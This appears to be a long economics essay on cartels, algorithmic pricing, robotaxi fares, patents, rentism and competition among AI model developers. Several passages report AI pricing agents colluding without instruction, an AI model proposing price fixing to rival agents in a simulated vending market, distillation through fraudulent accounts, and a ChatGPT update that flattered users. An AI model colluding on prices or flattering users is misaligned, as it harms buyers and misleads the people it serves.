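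Cheating ended fewer than one in ten cartel episodes in the 19 industries with detailed case studies that Levenstein and Suslow compared, although economists used to expect secret cheating to destroy most cartels. New competitors ended just over a third of the episodes, and disputes over how to share the market ended about a quarter. In broader samples, cheating and internal conflict account for between a quarter and three fifths of failures, but these figures combine open disputes with secret discounts.

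Cartels that last usually have some way to monitor their members. One is a joint sales agency, which sells every member's output so that none can secretly offer a discount. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifts were much less likely to break up. Those that had to punish suspected cheats were more likely to fail.

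Government support helps more than any of this, because a state can also keep out newcomers. Among the broad samples in the 2006 review, 40 Japanese export cartels with active state backing lasted longest, at ten years on average. Between 1933 and 1935 the US government approved about 700 industry codes that in effect exempted firms from antitrust law, and the steel makers kept co-operating after the Supreme Court struck the scheme down. Government support was not enough for American salt producers in the nineteenth century. Some state governments supported their cartels, but each cartel collapsed within a year or two because it was too easy to start producing salt.

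So Veblen was right that private collusion is usually a poor way to keep output down for long, though five to ten years of high prices still costs buyers a lot. He was less convincing in treating restriction as the normal state of industry, because most of the evidence comes from industries where somebody tried to collude, and it doesn't show in how many industries nobody tried.

### When software sets the prices

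Software could make collusion easier by speeding up the response to cheating. Suppose n equal firms share a monopoly profit of Π in each period. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes all of Π once, after which the agreement collapses and it earns nothing more. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit one period later. Staying loyal pays if

Π/n × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Ten firms need δ of at least 0.9 to sustain collusion. At a 12% annual interest rate, δ is about 0.89 if they take a year to notice a price cut, so cheating is profitable. If they notice within a month, δ is about 0.99, and even a hundred firms could in principle sustain collusion. Programs that check rivals' prices every few minutes shorten the detection time much further.

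Programs may also learn to collude without instructions, as in the experiments that Lombardelli and Patel mention. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market with two sellers. Each seller was a program that used Q-learning, keeping a table of how profitable each price had been in each situation and trying random prices less often as it learned. The programs could choose among 15 prices, saw only the prices from the previous period, and had no way to communicate.

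The researchers measured profits on a scale where 0 is the profit when each seller considers only its own immediate gain and 100% is the profit of a monopoly. The programs' profits typically ended up between 70% and 90%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next period, and both prices then climbed back over the following periods. Economists call this pattern of punishment and return collusion, as distinct from a failure to find the competitive price. In the main setting, profits fell from 85% on this scale with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

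The programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down. At one price change every five minutes, that is about eight years, during which a firm would lose money on random prices while its customers and rivals changed. A firm could train its software in a simulation first, but only against a simulated rival. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2024) also found that the result depends on how the programs learn. Prices were close to the competitive level when a program also calculated what it would have earned at the prices it did not choose.

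Language models remove much of the objection about speed. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a similar two-seller market. The instructions asked for high long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Within 300 periods, prices were well above the competitive level. They were lower, but still above it, when the instructions added that a lower price usually sells more units. The plans the models wrote for themselves often aimed to avoid price wars. In 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, let models running competing vending machines email each other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, proposed fixing prices to its rivals, and they agreed.

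Both experiments use a few similar sellers and leave out customers who shop elsewhere, new competitors and the threat of legal action. The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software, by 28% in a 2020 version of the study. The researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted it. Even so, better demand forecasting cannot easily explain a gain that appears only when both stations use the software.

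The main legal test of holding back output involves landlords. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents. In 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one landlord, which had aimed to keep 97% or 98% of its flats full, found after it started using the software that it earned more by raising rents and leaving some flats empty. This resembles the idle plant Veblen described, though a single landlord with local market power could discover on its own that leaving flats empty was more profitable.

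The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave it private lease data, which it used to recommend rents to all of them, and that it pressed them to accept. In effect, they alleged that its software worked as a joint sales agency. RealPage denied wrongdoing. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' private data to set current rents, train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old, and accept a monitor, but would pay no fine. Landlords sued in a separate class action agreed to pay more than $141 million.

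Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimated that co-ordination through such software added about $25 a month to the average affected rent. They also found that buildings using it lowered rents faster in a downturn, as they would if the software forecast demand well. Courts have been less willing to act when competitors do not share private data. In 2025 a US appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, because the hotels had not agreed with each other to use it and did not share confidential information through it.

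### Robotaxis: withheld rides or too few cars?

A driverless taxi should eventually be cheaper than one with a driver, so robotaxi fares are an early test of whether savings from automation reach buyers. So far the fares have been higher. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, found that a ride in San Francisco in spring 2025 cost an average of $20.43 with Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, $15.58 with Uber and $14.44 with Lyft. In a comparison from the following winter, Waymo averaged $19.69, Uber $17.47 and Lyft $15.47. Waymo's premium over Uber had fallen from 31% to 13%, mostly because Uber's fares had risen. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) reported that a ride with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, could also cost more than an Uber.

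A high fare alone does not show that a firm is withholding rides. If Waymo has a fixed number of cars and more riders than they can carry, a higher fare rations the rides, and a lower one would only lengthen the queue. The extra income is then closer to the rent Ricardo described on scarce farmland than to a monopolist's profit from holding back output. Some riders will also pay more to ride without a stranger in the car.

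The available signs mostly suggest that rides are limited by a small fleet, not by cars held back. Waymo runs about 3,000 cars, according to the technology blog *Tesla Robotaxi vs Waymo* (Hale, 2026). The company reported more than 400,000 rides a week early in 2026, or about 19 a day for each car, so few are likely to be parked on purpose. *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) reports that in June the company began selling a monthly plan that includes priority in getting a car, which is worth buying only if there is a wait. However, the subscription also gives Waymo some income from the shortage, and a firm that wanted to restrict rides would order fewer cars rather than park those it has. Outsiders can't yet tell whether Waymo is growing slowly by choice or because of factories, permits and safety work.

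Waymo also has to compete with human drivers. The data firm YipitData estimates that robotaxis took 15% of the value of ride bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). A company with that share cannot charge much more than the fare for a human-driven ride unless riders think its service is better.

Competition from robotaxis has not lowered those human-driven fares either. Gridwise, a company that collects data from ride-hailing drivers, found that San Francisco riders paid the same on human-driven services while the platforms' fees fell 47% and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. The competition there seems to have reduced the platforms' share without benefiting riders. In Los Angeles, by contrast, drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data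 reported by Tidmarsh (2026) in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*.

If many human drivers quit, they will do less to hold down robotaxi fares, which will then depend on how many driverless companies serve each city. According to Sherwood News, Waymo offered rides in 11 US markets in spring 2026, while Tesla and Zoox operated in only a few. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, recommends that regulators allow open entry, ban contracts that lock riders in, and require each company to keep enough cars for emergencies. Fares will be a better test of whether companies are withholding supply once they can get as many cars as they want. If fares then stay far above the cost of a ride in cities with a single operator but fall where two or three compete, the gap will be a measure of withheld supply.

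## Patents, copyright and technical locks

A robotaxi company needs more cars to carry more riders, but it can run the same driving software in all of them. Software is non-rival, as are chair designs and drug formulas. Since hardly anyone pays for information that is free to copy, owners restrict its use with patents, copyright, secrecy, contracts and digital locks.

### Why a free design may never exist

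The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that anyone should be able to use a new production method for no more than the cost of passing it on. If a fee deters a workshop from using a better way to weld chairs, the loss is pure waste. But if the method is free, nobody has a financial reason to pay for the research. Arrow pointed out that private inventors earn money by turning their discoveries into property, and that the better they succeed at this, the less people use the discoveries.

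Without legal protection, information is hard to sell. The first buyer can reproduce it and undercut the seller. Buyers also can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. The inventor could keep the method secret and use it alone, but other firms might make better use of it. Nordhaus (1967), in *The Optimal Life of a Patent*, expected that some firms in an unregulated market would not produce information, some would hide it, and others would sell it with little competition. He studied patents because he considered all of these outcomes inefficient.

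### How long a patent should last

William Nordhaus treated the length of a patent as a trade-off, and Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, restate his model in a simple form. A firm spends c on an invention, succeeds with probability p, and then earns a profit of π a year until the patent expires after t years. To avoid discounting, they assume that profits grow at the rate of interest. Unless the invention becomes obsolete first, the research pays if

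p × t × π ≥ c, or t ≥ c/(pπ)

A longer patent term makes some inventions worth attempting that would otherwise lose money. It also keeps prices high for longer on inventions that firms would have made anyway.

Assume that the figures for the earlier market, with demand P = 100 − Q and no production cost, are annual, that research always succeeds, and that a design stays useful for 20 years. A monopolist then earns 2,500 a year and causes a deadweight loss of 1,250 a year. An easy design that costs 12,500 to develop needs a five-year patent to recover that cost, and a hard one that costs 30,000 needs twelve years. Lengthening all patents from five years to twelve adds 8,750 of deadweight loss for each easy design. It also makes the hard design possible, which is worth 55,000 to society after subtracting its development cost and its own deadweight loss. The longer term is a net gain if there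 are six easy designs for every hard one, and a net loss if there are seven.

To choose how long patents should last, a government would need to know how much extra research a longer patent produces. Budish and colleagues found that almost half a century of work had produced essentially no credible evidence on this. Studies of a Japanese reform in 1988, of drug patent laws in 26 countries and of major changes in 60 countries over 150 years found no measurable rise in domestic research. These results are weak evidence against patents, because a firm that sells worldwide has little reason to respond to a change in one small country. Another study implied that an extra year of protection raises patent filings by 66%, but firms may only have changed when they filed. Budish and colleagues' own research on cancer drugs implies that each extra year increases research by 7% to 24%, but this relies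 on the very strong assumption that shorter clinical trials encourage research only by leaving more of the patent to run.

Nordhaus's model also treats the date of an invention as fixed. According to *A Minimum Optimal Patent Term*, a more valuable patent leads firms to invent sooner, and a patent that starts sooner can end sooner, so up to a certain length, a longer term benefits buyers as well as inventors. Scherer (2014), in *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection*, points out that the model omits the head start that the first firm in a market has even without a patent, which favours shorter terms.

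### Monopoly as a temporary prize

Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), thought that economists focused too much on monopoly prices. He cared more about competition from new products and methods, which can destroy an established firm. In his view, people fund such attempts in the hope of monopoly profit, which lasts only until somebody invents something better.

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned this into a formal theory in *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992). Simplified, if a monopoly earns π a year, the interest rate is r, and h is the yearly chance that a better invention replaces it, the monopoly is worth

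V = π/(r + h)

At 5% interest, a profit of 10 a year is worth 200 if nobody can ever replace the firm, but only 50 if the chance of replacement is 15% a year. Expecting fast progress later therefore discourages research now. Aghion and Howitt also showed that a market can do too little research, because later inventors build on each discovery without paying for it. It can also do too much, because an innovator counts the profit it takes from the previous monopolist as a gain, although society gains nothing from that transfer.

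Schumpeter's argument works best for monopolies that newcomers can win. Arrow's 1962 paper also gives a reason to expect less innovation from a monopolist that feels secure. In the earlier example, a machine that cuts the unit cost from 60 to 10 raises a monopolist's profit from 400 to 2,025, a gain of 1,625. An outsider who patents the same machine in a competitive market gains the full 2,025, because it had no profit to lose. Society would gain 3,250 if every firm could use the machine, so neither inventor has as much reason to develop it as society does.

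### Frase's rentism

In *Anti-Star Trek* (2010), Peter Frase considers an extreme case of the conflict between free copying and private profit. He asks how a system of money, profit and class power could survive in a world with two features of the television series *Star Trek*, a "replicator" that makes any object at the press of a button and nearly free energy. His essay *Four Futures* (2011) and 2016 book of the same title compare this world with three others, which differ in whether resources are plentiful and whether people are equal. He calls plenty with equality communism and plenty with hierarchy rentism.

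In a rentist society, a company licenses people to use a replicator, and the licence forbids them to use it to make another. They also pay a fee for each object they make, so someone who wants a cup of tea pays the owner of the pattern for tea. Frase uses a comparison from the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine to show that ordinary property does not give its owner this sort of power. A café that sells you a coffee can't tell you how to drink it, but the owner of an idea can tell you what to do with your own copy. He regards rentism as a different system from capitalism because the owners live by charging for access instead of employing people to make goods. In *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, an interview with Karlin, he compared these owners with landlords and with the holder of a patent on a life-saving drug.

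Frase thinks the system would have trouble finding customers. Since replicators do all the physical work, he suggests people could earn their licence fees by designing new patterns, marketing them, suing people who infringe them, or doing "guard labour", the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev's term for enforcing property claims. He doubts these jobs would employ enough people, because software could do much of the marketing, legal work and guarding, and many people design things for free. The owners as a group would benefit from a tax on profits that gave customers money to spend, but each owner would rather the others paid it, and lending to customers would only postpone the problem.

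He also considers why the owners would bother, since they could replicate whatever they liked. Perhaps none of them would own enough patterns to live on, so somebody with the rights to apples would still need money for everything else. Or they might value their power over other people for its own sake.

A shortage of customers might harm the owners less than Frase supposes, because issuing an extra licence costs them nothing and they can cut the price to whatever people can afford. In the zero-cost example, if every buyer could pay only half as much as before, the most profitable price would fall from 50 to 25. The owners would still sell 50 units, so their income would halve but no more people would go without. If some people lost their whole income while others lost nothing, however, the owners would have little reason to lower the price, and the poorest would get nothing. Techdirt's *Star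 Trek In The Age Of Intellectual Property* raises a different objection, that cheap replicated goods would create jobs by increasing demand for related things that a replicator cannot make.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in Overcoming Bias' *Why Hate Anti-Star Trek?* that new designs would be the main source of value in such a world, so their creators deserve to be paid. Frase (2011) replied in *Anti-Star Trek Revisited* that paying someone for a good idea is different from paying them every time anyone uses it. Arrow had made the same distinction, writing that an ideal socialist economy would separate the inventor's reward from any charge to users. A government could do this with prizes or grants, if it could judge what an invention was worth.

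Enforcing the licences may be impractical. P2P Foundation's *Book of the Day* (2017), a review of the book, calls rentism utterly implausible. It argues that people who break digital locks are generally well ahead of those who design them, and that file-sharing has already pushed the price of a song down to roughly the value of a convenient, reliable copy. Patents have been cheap to enforce when a few large companies made a few models and sold them through a few national chains. Suing tens of thousands of neighbourhood workshops would cost far more.

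The objection is strong if people control their own machines, but weaker if the machine checks each pattern before making anything, because the pattern's owner then doesn't have to catch people copying it. Many colour photocopiers already refuse to copy banknotes. In Frase's example, the licence on the replicator is therefore more important than the licence on tea, and rentism would depend on preventing people from building unlicensed replicators.

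US patents on manufacturing techniques also expire after 20 years, and anyone could then use a replicator to make more replicators. Copyright lasts much longer, but it generally doesn't protect the way a useful object works. Under present law, people content with 20-year-old goods could avoid most of the fees. Frase replies that laws can change when powerful owners want them to, and that this will be easier if the public comes to see copying as theft and stops regarding intellectual property as a necessary evil. The 1998 extension of US copyright supports his argument, but the history of patents supports it less, because the US term was 17 years from grant for more than a century and has been 20 years from filing since 1995.

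### Did Watt's patent hold back steam?

Both sides of the patent debate cite the history of the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines but burned a lot of coal, because it heated and cooled the same cylinder at every stroke. James Watt's separate condenser, patented in 1769, removed most of that waste. In 1775, with the help of his rich partner Matthew Boulton, Watt obtained an Act of Parliament that extended the patent to 1800.

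In *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008), Boldrin and Levine argue that Watt's steam engine patent held back progress. Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while the patent was in force and more than 4,000 a year over the next thirty years. Fuel efficiency changed little under the patent but rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. Boulton and Watt stopped Jonathan Hornblower's improved two-cylinder engine in court because it used their condenser. Watt himself had to use a less efficient gear until James Pickard's patent on using a crank to produce rotary motion expired in 1794. Boulton and Watt had covered their costs by 1783, and even after their patent expired in 1800 they kept up their price and received more orders, which fits Scherer's point about being first.

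Boldrin and Levine also raised the possibility of a much larger effect. In an earlier draft, *Case Against Intellectual Monopoly*, they wrote that the evidence suggested Watt had set the industrial revolution back by a decade or two, but in the book they posed this as a question.

George Selgin and John Turner dispute the story. Their *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006) argued that the claim of a two-decade delay rested on a distorted account of the record, and their review of the book, *Watt, Again?*, found many of the same faults. Their fullest reply, *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011), concerns high-pressure steam, the main advance after 1800. It attributes the late arrival of high-pressure steam to other causes, including a widespread belief that the engines were too dangerous. It adds that the patent may even have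 hastened the advance, because the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick returned to high pressure to avoid Watt's condenser. Bottomley's *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?* (2021) used new archival material to argue that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license.

Watt's patent is unlikely to have delayed the whole industrial revolution. Langlois (2010), in *Intellectual Steam*, cites Nick von Tunzelmann's calculation that British national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1% lower without Watt's engine. However, this figure covers only the engine's value in 1800, not the value of any later improvements that the patent delayed.

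The best evidence on those improvements comes from the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was expensive. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how Boulton and Watt put up 49 pumping engines there between 1777 and 1801. They charged each mine a third of its fuel savings over a Newcomen engine. The mine kept the rest, so the fee probably priced few mines out. The mine owners still came to resent it, partly because the largest payments fell in winter, when the mines produced least. Boulton and Watt probably did more harm by refusing licences to local engineers who wanted to improve the engine. Some mines installed unlicensed engines, and the courts upheld the patent in 1799.

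The patent was apparently not the only obstacle to better engines. According to Nuvolari, the mine owners enjoyed the relief from fees after it expired and neglected their engines for about a decade. In 1811 the mine managers began a monthly report comparing every engine's design and performance. Trevithick then built a high-pressure pumping engine and left others free to copy it. From 1821 to the early 1840s the average engine's output per bushel of coal rose by about 80%. Cornwall was a leading centre of steam engineering, but its engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British steam-engine patents granted between 1750 and 1852.

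Nuvolari blames Watt's patent for slowing innovation, and the refused licences support him at least for Cornwall in the 1780s and 1790s. But the Cornish mines also had an unusual reason to share what they learned, since their investors often held shares in several mines and profited from an improvement in any of them.

### When governments forced patents open

Watt's patent is a single case with no good comparison. Compulsory licensing, in which a government lets others use a patented invention without the owner's consent, is a better test because researchers can compare inventions licensed this way with similar ones that were not.

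During the First World War the United States seized German-owned patents, and after the war it licensed them to American firms. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena, in *Compulsory Licensing* (2012), studied nearly 130,000 chemical inventions. They compared patenting before and after the war in narrow fields of chemistry where the government had licensed German patents and in fields where it had not. Patenting by American inventors rose by about 20% in the licensed fields, after a delay of several years.

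*Compulsory Licensing and Innovation* (2017), by Joerg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Moser, examines patents in Germany and finds that invention there was 28% higher in the fields where Germans had lost their patents. Nordhaus's trade-off suggests it should have been lower. New American competition may have pushed German firms to stay ahead. However, both studies concern a seizure that few firms could have foreseen. A company that expected governments to open every successful patent might spend less on research.

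The second case involved the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly. The Justice Department sued in 1949, alleging that Bell shut rivals out of the market for telephone equipment. Under the January 1956 consent decree that settled the case, Bell had to license all of its roughly 7,800 existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), by Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer, compares how often other companies' patents cited Bell's with citations to similar patents owned by others. Such citations are a rough sign of later inventions building on earlier ones. Citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17% in the first five years, mostly because of young and small companies.

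The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Opening patents does little where the owner has another way to keep rivals out, and Bell still ran most of the country's telephone network and bought its equipment from its own manufacturing arm. A newcomer could use the patents for free but had almost nobody to sell telephone equipment to.

None of the three studies measured prices, so they are better evidence about invention than about scarcity. They weaken the argument that invention always depends on strong patents.

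### Locks that need no patent

A patent helps rivals because the inventor has to publish how the invention works and the right expires. Secrecy gives rivals neither benefit, but Arrow doubted that it could last long, because using information tends to reveal it and employees take what they know to new jobs.

Closed AI models are harder to copy than the inventions Arrow had in mind. Customers send requests to the company's computers and get back answers, while the model's trained parameters stay on the company's machines. Customers therefore have no file to copy, unlike people who buy a song, although a thief or a departing employee might still take the parameters.

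A rival can collect a large number of a model's answers and use them to train its own model, a technique called distillation. The terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict customers from using model output to build competing models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

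Such terms can restrict a rival more than a patent does. Anyone may read a patent and try to design around it, as Selgin and Turner think Trevithick did, but a customer who accepts these terms gives up one way of learning from the product. The terms bind only people who accept them, however, and the company has to work out which customers are really competitors. Open-weight models also limit what the owner of a closed model can gain from its terms.

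Manufacturers can put locks in physical machines too. *How Capitalism Makes Us Less Safe* (Rushkoff, 2022) describes John Deere tractors that only an authorised technician with the right computer codes can service. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Deere in January 2025, alleging that it raised the cost of repairs by supplying full repair software only to its own dealers. Deere denied this. In Poland, security researchers reported in December 2023 that software on some Newag trains stopped them from running after they had spent days at independent repair workshops. Newag denied installing the code and sued the researchers.

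In these cases the maker sells the machine but restricts repairs. As with leasing, the maker keeps some control over the machine and can go on charging for it, but the buyer has paid the full price. Since 1998 US law has also made it illegal in most cases to bypass a digital lock that protects a copyrighted program. Officials grant exemptions for three years at a time, and farm machinery has had one since 2015. The locks themselves do not expire, so if Frase's replicators had them, the makers could go on blocking unlicensed patterns long after the patents had run out.

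### If AI makes research cheap

The break-even term in the Nordhaus formula, c/(pπ), gets shorter if AI reduces the cost of research. If AI halves the cost of an attempt and doubles the chance of success, the term falls to a quarter, and the hard design that needed twelve years needs three. A larger market also shortens the term, since it raises the yearly profit. Boldrin and Levine conclude in *IP and Market Size* (2016) that protection should shrink as the market grows.

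But cheaper research also makes new projects worthwhile. In the example, a very hard design that cost 200,000 was not worth making, because its total value over 20 years was only 100,000. At a quarter of the cost, it yields a net benefit of 25,000 even with a 20-year monopoly, but it needs the full 20 years to pay for itself. Extending the term from three years to 20 wastes 21,250 on every design that would have been made anyway, so the extension is worthwhile only if very hard designs are nearly as common as the rest. Cheap research therefore weakens the case for long protection in general, but the case can remain strong in fields with many expensive projects.

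Drugs are probably such a field. A 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine* reported a trial of rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease. Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose the drug's biological target and design the molecule, and says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug. The trial results appeared more than four years after the company chose the candidate, and with 71 patients the trial was too small to settle whether the drug works. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues more generally that when a result depends on a chain of tasks, the tasks that resist automation limit the whole, even if the others become almost free. Budish and colleagues had already reasoned that drugs should have longer patents than software if firms would develop software more readily without them.

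US law already offers no protection for some machine-made designs. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that material generated entirely by AI does not qualify for copyright, and a federal appeals court ruled that March that an author must be human. The Patent Office kept the rule that only people can be inventors in guidance issued in November 2025. Frase thought computers might one day do some of the designing in a rentist society. Under current law, neither copyright nor a patent would cover the patterns they made unless a person could claim a real part in making them.

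Owners could respond by relying more on secrecy. A company whose AI model can design a chair on request doesn't need to own the pattern for the chair, because it can charge for the request. The large expense is then training the model, which the company can recover by keeping the model on its own computers. This protection lasts until a rival builds or obtains an equally good model.

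## Whether rivals can enter: AI models, chips and computing power

Building an equally good model takes money, computing power, data and skilled people, and economists disagree about how hard these are for a newcomer to get. Those who think it is hard point first to the cost of training. Before an AI company can sell any answers, it has to run thousands of chips for weeks or months to set the model's parameters. After that, each answer is cheap to produce. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that the computing power Google used to train Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. When they wrote, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and this was probably close to what they cost to produce.

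### The case for a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. If training costs F and each query costs c, one firm can answer Q queries for F + cQ. Two firms that split the queries spend 2F + cQ. A firm's average cost per query falls as it answers more of them, so the larger firm can undercut a smaller rival with an equally good model. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that AI applications have this cost structure. Korinek and Vipra add that a single model can edit text, plan holidays and check computer code, which spreads its training cost over many markets.

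Spending on computing power to train the largest models had also grown about threefold a year for 15 years. Korinek and Vipra wrote that, by simple extrapolation, a model could cost a trillion dollars to train by the end of the decade, though by their own figures the cost would be about $350 billion in 2030 and $1 trillion in 2031. They expected growth to slow eventually, because no industry can grow faster than the whole economy forever.

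Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, another legal scholar, also worry about user data. A popular product collects more conversations, which its owner can use to improve the model and attract more users. If this effect is strong, an early lead could become permanent even without a cost advantage.

Ownership links between the layers of the industry could have a similar effect. A cloud company with a stake in one AI developer could give it priority access to scarce chips, or it could absorb a start-up before it becomes a competitor. By late 2024 Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. OpenAI asked investors in its October 2024 funding round not to back its rivals. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the smaller Inflection AI and paid it $650 million for a licence, which gave Microsoft much of what a takeover would have.

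Korinek and Vipra did not think a monopoly had formed. In September 2023 they had described GPT-4 as far ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard based on people's choices between two anonymous answers. The top model, from OpenAI, would beat Google's best in only about 55% of comparisons. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

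### How fast followers catch up

Goldstein and Salib (*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, 2026) accept that training costs a lot and use costs little, but argue that the training cost is small relative to the market. They suppose that training a leading model costs $1 billion and serving its users costs $5 billion. One firm would then spend $6 billion, and two firms sharing the market would spend $7 billion. A second firm could make up for the extra $1 billion by offering a slightly better or merely different product, and some people already prefer Claude to ChatGPT for particular tasks.

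They mainly argue that followers catch up quickly and cheaply. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has halved about every eight months. Ability also rises slowly with spending, so a rival with a tenth of the budget can get fairly close to the leader. They compare this to railways: if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, the first railway could not have stayed a monopoly for long. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, which nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o when it came out about seven months later, in December 2024. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at a little over $5 million, whereas GPT-4 had cost OpenAI more than $100 million.

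That figure covers V3's final training run and leaves out the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. But the eight-month halving explains only part of the saving. Over the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3, it would have cut the cost by about 84%, from $100 million to $16 million. The rest has to come from better design, a smaller model or distillation, which means learning from the leader's answers. If followers rely on distillation, they may find it harder to keep up, because the leading companies forbid it and try to block it.

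A model that is almost as good as the newest one may also earn much less. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models released in the six months before September 2026 brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A rival that is always six months behind offers something like the models that most of Anthropic's customers, measured by spending, have already moved on from. It will still win buyers who care more about price, but it puts less pressure on the price of the newest model.

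Goldstein and Salib also think user data matters much less than it did. Developers used to improve models mainly by training them on more human writing. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. This makes a good supply of problems and simulated workplaces the scarce input. Giving users' reactions too much weight can also make a model worse, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update led ChatGPT to flatter people.

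This is a better reply to the data argument than to the cost argument. Reinforcement learning takes many attempts at each problem, so it replaces data with computing power and engineers, which rich companies can buy more of. Goldstein and Salib concede that data from real work could matter again for jobs that are hard to simulate, such as an electrician's. Companies whose AI agents already work inside thousands of businesses would have a head start in collecting that data.

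The fierce competition they describe is also hard to sustain. If several firms sell the same thing and undercut one another until the price equals the marginal cost of a query, none of them recovers its training cost. Some then leave the market, and the survivors can raise their prices. Several firms can last only if something keeps prices above marginal cost, such as real differences between their products, a shortage of computing power or a temporary lead. Goldstein and Salib welcome temporary leads as a reward for innovation. But a company that spends $1 billion on a model and leads for only six months has to earn profits at a rate of about $2 billion a year during that time to recover its spending.

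Catching up could become harder if AI does more of the research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI speed up its own improvement, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. A company whose best model is unreleased would then do research faster than competitors who can study only its released one. The steady eight-month halving comes from a period when people did most of the work on all sides, so it is a poor guide to what happens when AI does more of it.

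### Prices, lags and market shares

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) collects 62 published prices from 2020 to 2026 and the prices of 318 models on 28 March 2026 from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does better on most tests, cost $0.10 in February 2025, a 300-fold fall in under two years.

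Du estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, but finds no clear trend for top-tier models. These estimates are rough, because they explain less than a third of the variation in prices, and Du lists GPT-4 as a top-tier model but then uses it to illustrate the mid-priced trend. In November 2026, Anthropic's list prices ranged from $2 per million input tokens for Sonnet 5.5 to $10 for Fable 5.1, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Prices per token understate what people pay for a finished job, because newer models use many more tokens to reason through it.

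A monopolist also cuts its price when its costs fall, so what happens when a rival arrives is a better test of competition than falling prices alone. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power rather than cost. This conclusion assumes that DeepSeek was making money at $0.55 and that the two models were equally good. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of its next reasoning model, o3, from $10 to $2. OpenAI credited more efficient software, but a company with no rivals would have had less reason to pass on so much of the saving.

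Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary with the method. Goldstein and Salib use a figure of six months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combined many test scores into one index and timed how long open-weight models took to match each leading closed model. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. Both figures are lags on tests, which developers can train for, so the lag on long, messy work may be larger.

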